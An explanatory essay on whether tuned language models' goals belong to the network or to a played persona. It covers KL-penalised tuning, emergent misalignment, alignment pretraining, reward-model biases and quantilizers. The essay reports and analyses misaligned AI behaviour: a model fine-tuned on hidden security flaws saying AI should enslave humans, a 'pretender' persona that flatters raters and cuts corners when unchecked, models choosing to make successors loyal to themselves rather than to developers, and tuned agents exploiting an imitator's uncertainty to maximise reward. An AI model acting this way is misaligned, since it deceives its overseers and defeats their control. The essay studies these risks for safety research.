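On a rival account, goals help to predict what language models write, but they don't belong to the predictor. In *Simulators*, an essay from September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a person looking for lunch, but the person's goals don't belong to the laws. Janus likewise calls the network a simulator and the people and machines in its text simulacra, which may have goals. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers had divided future AI into agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions, but janus thinks models like GPT are none of these.

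The essay's central claim is that a predictor can portray agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. One network can write both sides of an argument, or give a villain a clever plan and then have it fail because that fits the story. When the scene ends, the villain and his goals disappear, and nothing in the network's training would lead it to preserve them.

Some people reply that the network is still an agent whose only goal is to play roles or predict text well. Janus answers that such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Pretraining gives no reason to expect this, because the training texts are fixed in advance. The network's predictions never change what it has to predict next, so training never rewards such efforts.

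This is a strong argument about base models, but it does not apply to reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own text and the results determine how its weights change. Janus also treats reinforcement learning as the usual way to create agents.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the idea with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Each answer narrowed the set of objects consistent with the conversation, but the chatbot never chose one of them while answering.

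Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character a chatbot plays. The conversation narrows the range of possible characters but never selects one. On their view, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions". They are discussing base models before reinforcement learning, and they concede that once a model can act through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". For example, someone who pays a fraudulent invoice emailed by a model loses the same amount whether the model is a swindler or only playing one.

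The rival account therefore does little to weaken the argument from conditioning as a guide to what a system will do. It mainly changes predictions about when the goals will disappear. A new prompt, a change of scene or a small amount of training could remove a goal that belongs to a character, whereas a goal that belongs to the network should survive such changes.

### What training leaves undecided

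Even if tuning does produce a conditioned predictor, we may not know what it is conditioned on. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider a model tuned to be helpful. The condition it has learned might be "This is a very helpful AI", but it could also be "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "The following text is helpful". All three are consistent with good performance in training. They lead to different behaviour only in situations that training did not cover, such as one where an AI pretending to be helpful would expect nobody to check its work.

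The mathematics of the tilted distribution shows why more training of the same kind doesn't settle the matter. If the base model is uncertain which character c is writing, then at the optimum

P(c | O = 1) ∝ P(c) · E[exp(r(x)/β) | c]

where O is the optimality variable and the average runs over the texts that the character would write. Suppose the base model gives the helpful AI a probability of 99% and the pretender 1%. If both would write the same answers during training, the last factor is the same for both, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however small β is. If the pretender flatters raters and earns 0.5 more on every answer, then at β = 0.1 its odds rise by a factor of exp(5), or 148, and its probability becomes 60%. Preference tuning can thus make a pretender the more likely character without anyone having rewarded pretence as such.

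Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example in which people reward a model for beautiful pictures. The model might learn to predict a more beautiful world, a world that suits one rater's taste, or a person who wants to please that rater. They suggest basing the reward on the log of a person's estimate of a probability, to give it a clear meaning, or at least limiting the reward's size so it cannot move the model too far from the base. These measures would reduce a flatterer's advantage but could not distinguish between two characters who earn the same reward.

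They are also unsure whether tuning produces a conditioned predictor, a claim they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. The main alternative is that it produces some kind of agent. A KL penalty makes the hypothesis more plausible, while mode collapse suggests that tuned models may depart from exact conditioning in other, more worrying ways. Developers who want a safe predictor may therefore get an agent instead. It is also possible that current methods can only produce predictors, which would be a problem for developers who want something else.

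### Emergent misalignment and the selection of a persona

Experiments since 2025 suggest that tuning does select something like a character. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a small set of selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one kind of bad behaviour led to bad behaviour in general.

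Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain the result in *The Persona Selection Model* by asking what sort of person would write such code. They argue that a model learns to portray many personas during pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like. A malicious person is more likely than a competent and ethical one to secretly insert a security flaw, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in other respects too.

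The best support for this explanation comes from changing the prompts while keeping the answers the same. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it suggests instruction-following rather than malice, and training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. If training only strengthened particular outputs, we would not expect such a large difference. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

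The 20% figure does not fit exact Bayesian updating well. Suppose a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as an honest one to write a hidden flaw, and the prior odds of malice are 1 in 1,000. Two examples would make malice more likely than not, and 6,000 would make it practically certain. Yet the tuned model gave acceptable answers to most questions. Perhaps the training also made other characters more likely, such as a careless programmer who means no harm. Or perhaps each training step changes the model much less than a full update would. Persona selection correctly predicts the direction of the change, but it does not yet include a formula for its size.

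Research on models' internal activity also supports the explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that emergent misalignment was strongly controlled by a pattern of internal activity they linked to a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. Marks and colleagues add that the internal features for traits such as sycophancy and secrecy respond to human characters in ordinary text, and that artificially activating one of these features gives the Assistant the same trait.

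If a few hundred examples can remove a trait, the goals the model expressed were probably not deeply fixed in the network. This fits the view that they belonged to a persona. But the tests mostly asked the model what it thought or wanted. A character can say it wants to rule the world without pursuing that goal, so measuring goal-directedness would require tasks in which the model's actions could advance the goal.

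Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the persona accounts for everything a model does. One possibility they describe is that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. The opposite possibility is that it is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own goals. They also leave open how the answer might change in future models. Reinforcement learning could change it, because it can reward an outcome regardless of which character achieves it.

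Researchers could investigate whether a goal belongs to the network or to the character it plays by giving a tool-using model the same task under several incompatible personas. Suppose reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for passing tests, and researchers then asked it to play a programmer who cares only about readable code, a careless beginner, and a rival who wants the project to fail. If the model sacrificed readability to pass the tests in all three roles, the goal would appear to belong to the network. If its aims changed with the role, they would be better described as the character's.

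## Whether the base model's probabilities act as preferences

If a tuned model keeps the same goal whichever character it plays, that goal may come from the KL penalty rather than the reward. The penalty makes the model favour text that the base model already gave high probability, and this effect has the same form as a reward in the training objective.

### The price of an uncommon answer

Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into

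J(q) = E_q[r(x) + β · log π0(x)] + β · H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the tuned model's output. Each text earns its reward plus β times its log probability in the base model. In the three-answer example with β = 1, these totals are −0.51 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.30 for C. B comes first, although C has the highest reward and A the highest base probability. The entropy term then keeps the model from writing only B. Tuning a generator of random answers on these totals, with the same β, would lead to exactly the same optimum.

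To become as probable as a common text, a rare one needs a reward that is higher by β times the log of their base odds:

| Base odds against the rare text | Gap in log probability | Extra reward at β = 1 | Extra reward at β = 0.1 | Extra reward at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
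| 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0.05 |

The gap of 50 nats (units of natural log probability) in the last row is ordinary between long answers. If the base model gives each token of one answer about 10% more probability than each token of another, the gap reaches 50 nats after 500 tokens. At β = 0.1, the less likely answer needs 5 more points of reward to offset this gap. With a reward model fitted to human choices, raters would have to prefer that answer 99.3% of the time. They would have to prefer it only 56% of the time if the base model's odds against it were 10 to 1.

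These penalties apply to individual texts, and many texts can give the same advice. If all the wordings of a piece of advice get the same reward, the chance that the tuned model gives that advice depends on their total probability in the base model. Long advice may be as common as short advice even though any one wording of it is far less likely, because the entropy term rewards spreading probability over many wordings, which offsets the penalty for each wording's low probability.

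When β is very small, the base model only breaks ties between equally rewarded answers, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters match. For yes-or-no rewards, Dymetman shows that the advantage of the base model filtered to passing answers over other distributions that always pass shrinks to zero along with β.

### Whether this amounts to a preference

The base model's log probabilities qualify as preferences if we infer preferences from trade-offs, as economists do when they estimate how much people value a sea view from the extra rent they pay for one. The log probabilities help determine what the tuned model chooses, and they trade off against reward at a fixed rate.

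But rewards and base probabilities have different origins and respond to different things. Suppose a base model uses an outdated programming function 100 times as often as its safer replacement, because most code on the internet is old. If raters give the replacement 0.3 more reward, then at β = 0.1 the tuned model still writes the outdated function 83% of the time. If the prompt mentions that the project switched to the replacement last year, the base model's odds may reverse, because code in such a project usually uses the replacement, even though neither function has become better or worse. The base probability behaves more like a forecast of what the file will contain than like a preference, since a programmer who preferred the old function would still want to use it.

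The base model's distribution also resembles the habit prior of active inference. A commuter who drives towards a former workplace out of habit does not want to go there, even if turning the other way takes some effort.

A third objection is that the weight of these supposed preferences is a training setting, β. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the penalty on an uncommon answer a hundred times smaller, and dropping the penalty removes log π0 from the objective but leaves the reward. However, training without a penalty still starts from the base model and reinforces only answers that the model produces, which weakens the objection. The base model can also affect the reward.

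### Tendencies that outlast tuning

If base probabilities matter most where the reward doesn't favour any particular response, changing the pretraining text should change a tuned model's behaviour in situations that tuning hardly covers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of text, varying only its content about AI systems. One model was trained on the ordinary mixture, and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary mixture plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

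The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios with two options. In one, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any tuning:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
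|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary mixture. Adding the documents only during the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit.

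The safety examples in the tuning data dealt mainly with misuse, such as dangerous requests from users, while the scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The tuning data therefore included little about the choices in the test, and the default persona from pretraining largely persisted, as one would expect from the formula. Another result does not fit that expectation, because the model with extra documents about misaligned AI started out worst but did better after tuning than the one with the ordinary mixture. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a model's base odds alone do not determine how much tuning will change it. The scenarios are multiple-choice questions, so they measure what the model expects an assistant to choose rather than what it does in a long task.

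The method of tuning matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans. They used supervised fine-tuning to make eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from complete agreement with the Republican answers to almost complete agreement with the Democratic ones. They then tuned each version again on different mixtures of the two sides' answers.

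A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring every version back to an even balance with a mixture close to 50:50. DPO on a balanced mixture left the versions near where they had started, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. This is because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the proportions in its data, while in DPO evenly divided comparisons imply no difference in reward, so the reference model's odds remain. If those odds are 100 to 1 and β = 0.1, cancelling them requires a reward difference of 0.46, which corresponds to a 61% majority for the other side. With β = 1, the majority has to be 99%.

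For some starting versions, no mixture restored the balance when training included GRPO, probably because a one-sided model rarely produces the other side's answer, so the reward rarely reinforces it. The starting preference in these experiments came from earlier fine-tuning, not pretraining, but a reference model enters the objective the same way regardless of its origin.

### Familiar text in the reward

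Developers usually build a reward model by retraining a language model, so the reward model may inherit tendencies from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models by having them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in their word probabilities.

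To test whether human preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on identical comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With about 100,000 or more, most of it closed, but a gap remained between these models and one built on Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strongly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to write text. Removing the KL penalty may therefore leave some of the base model's influence in the reward scores.

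People's own taste for familiar text has a similar effect. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) model a rater's score as

r(x) = true quality + α · log π0(x) + noise

where α measures typicality bias, the tendency to prefer text that is more typical. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts that had equal ratings for correctness. The answer that a base model found more likely tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, with α ≈ 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. They fitted α to log probabilities per token, so these figures do not give the price of a whole text. Equal correctness also does not mean equal quality, since a familiar phrasing may be easier to understand, and part of this "bias" could be a reasonable judgement.

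Putting this score into the formula for the tilted distribution gives

p(x) ∝ π0(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β)

Suppose the base model makes the nurse in a story a woman nine times out of ten, and stories with male and female nurses are equally good. If raters are indifferent, the tuned model keeps the odds of 9 to 1. It inherited these odds from its training text, and nobody preferred them. If raters have a typicality bias with α equal to β, the base model's probabilities count twice, once through the penalty and once through the raters, so the odds become 81 to 1 and 98.8% of the nurses are women. The base log probability then represents a real preference held by the raters, which stays in the reward even if developers set β to zero.

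This account predicts that training on preference data will make outputs less varied, but that imitation alone may not. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

Tuned models also retain some information about what is typical that their usual answers don't show. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models kept answering California or Texas. When they asked for several states with a probability for each, the averaged probabilities came close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining corpus. So the same frequencies can serve as a forecast under one prompt and bias a choice under another.

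### Value rankings and what they motivate

Another way to look for preferences is to ask models to choose between states of the world. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate probabilities. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit

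P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ turns a standardized difference into a probability. A good fit means that a single ranking explains most of the choices. The fit improved with model size, and the largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples tested.

In one of the disturbing rankings, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, which Mazeika and colleagues calculated by fitting utility to the logarithm of the number of lives saved. If both curves have a slope of 1 in the natural logarithm, a ratio of ten corresponds to a constant utility difference of 2.30. This exchange rate is between outcomes in the world, not between texts as in the tuning objective.

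Larger models also had more similar rankings, and the researchers suggest that overlapping pretraining data may be the cause. Their experiments cannot show this, because most used chat models, which have also been tuned in similar ways.

Base models are hard to question directly because they have not learned to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues began all their training with supervised fine-tuning, because a model first has to learn to reply with an option number. Tice and colleagues included multiple-choice questions in the last part of base training for a similar reason. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) instead infers a base model's preference from the probabilities it gives to words that complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the". The model does not need to follow instructions for this, but a high probability for "dog" may only mean that many people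 write about loving dogs. The differences between Llama and Gemma also come from word probabilities. Base models therefore have measurable leanings towards some value-laden words, but the evidence for a coherent ranking of outcomes comes mainly from tuned models.

Even a coherent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven tuned models. The rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The outcome was high in the model's own ranking in one version and low in the other. Judges who did not know which outcome each piece was written for chose the work done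 for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models could have done better work, since urging them to try hard improved the result in 25 of the 28 combinations. They did worse work when the sponsor planned outcomes that most people would consider harmful, so they did not ignore the sponsor's plans entirely. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed, which would weaken the incentive even if the ranking was meaningful.

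The training objective suggests one reason for the gap. The term β log π0(x) favours text that is probable under the base model, whatever its consequences. A model can be very likely to answer "the child" when asked whether to save a child or a painting, without being any more likely to choose other words because they would help a child. A preference for helping children has to connect text with its consequences, and a high probability for one answer does not provide that connection.

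### How far a human-like base model limits harm

Some safety proposals rely on the base model to limit harmful actions that the reward doesn't discourage. If people rarely do terrible things, a system that stays close to human behaviour should rarely do them either. Jessica Taylor formalized this idea in her 2016 paper on quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, measured by the person's own probabilities, and draws one at random. With q = 1%, this is like collecting 10,000 human plans, keeping the 100 highest-scoring ones and picking one at random.

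A quantilizer is a filtered model whose check is "this action is in the top q". No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the base / q

This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, even one left out of the score. If one human plan in 100,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks a disastrous plan at most once in 1,000 times. A pure maximizer might pick one every time, because the best-scoring plan might be disastrous.

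The guarantee depends on the base behaviour being safe enough that a hundredfold increase in harm is tolerable, and on sampling whole plans rather than choosing each action separately. Keeping the top 10% of complete plans makes any plan at most ten times as likely, but keeping the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely.

A KL penalty gives a looser limit than quantilization does. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from its base. If the base takes some action once in a billion times, the quantilizer takes it at most once in ten million, but another policy with the same KL divergence could take it about 25% of the time. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, so nearly all of it can come from one very unlikely action.

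A language model is also only a predictor of human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues point out that a tuned model can be close to such a predictor in KL divergence without being close to the person it imitates, even if the predictor is itself close to that person. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it cannot rule the action out. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01. A tuned model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

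They prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any explanation that fits the person's behaviour so far, and a simple event that has never happened, such as a log file reaching its millionth line.
2. Construct a second explanation, in which the person behaves the same way until that event and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward.
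3. Both explanations fit all the evidence equally well, because the event has not happened yet. The second loses weight only because it takes longer to describe.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore still gives some probability to reward-maximizing behaviour, and a tuned agent can adopt this behaviour at a limited KL cost.

Each extra bit in an explanation's description halves its weight. If the second explanation takes 100 more bits, the KL penalty is at most about 69 nats, or 6.9 units of reward at β = 0.1. The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it acts, so a policy that collects slightly more reward each day will eventually make up for it. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

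This result undermines the idea that the base model's low probabilities reflect a human aversion to harm. A person who is unwilling to deceive others stays unwilling in new situations, but an imitator that is uncertain what the person would do there gives deception some probability. A quantilizer built on the imitator has the same weakness, because if the imitator gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, a quantilizer with q = 1% may take it every time.

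The theorem implies danger only if the agent is capable enough to find a policy with nearly maximal reward, that policy is harmful, and the KL allowance is large enough to cover the policy's description. Real networks also only roughly approximate the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues, writing in 2024, say that the systems of the time were too weak to show exactly the failure they predicted. But they found that the base version of Mixtral, an open language model, tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that an agent tuned from it exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper suspected that strange behaviour with a low KL divergence would still look strange in a summary. If so, a monitor that judged summaries might catch what a penalty on individual tokens misses, but the commenter noted that this would need testing.

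Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. Their imitator asks a person for help when it is uncertain what that person would do, so it does not have to assign probability to actions the person might never take. In theory, an agent regularized to this imitator would avoid the problem. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and they had no practical approximation to test.
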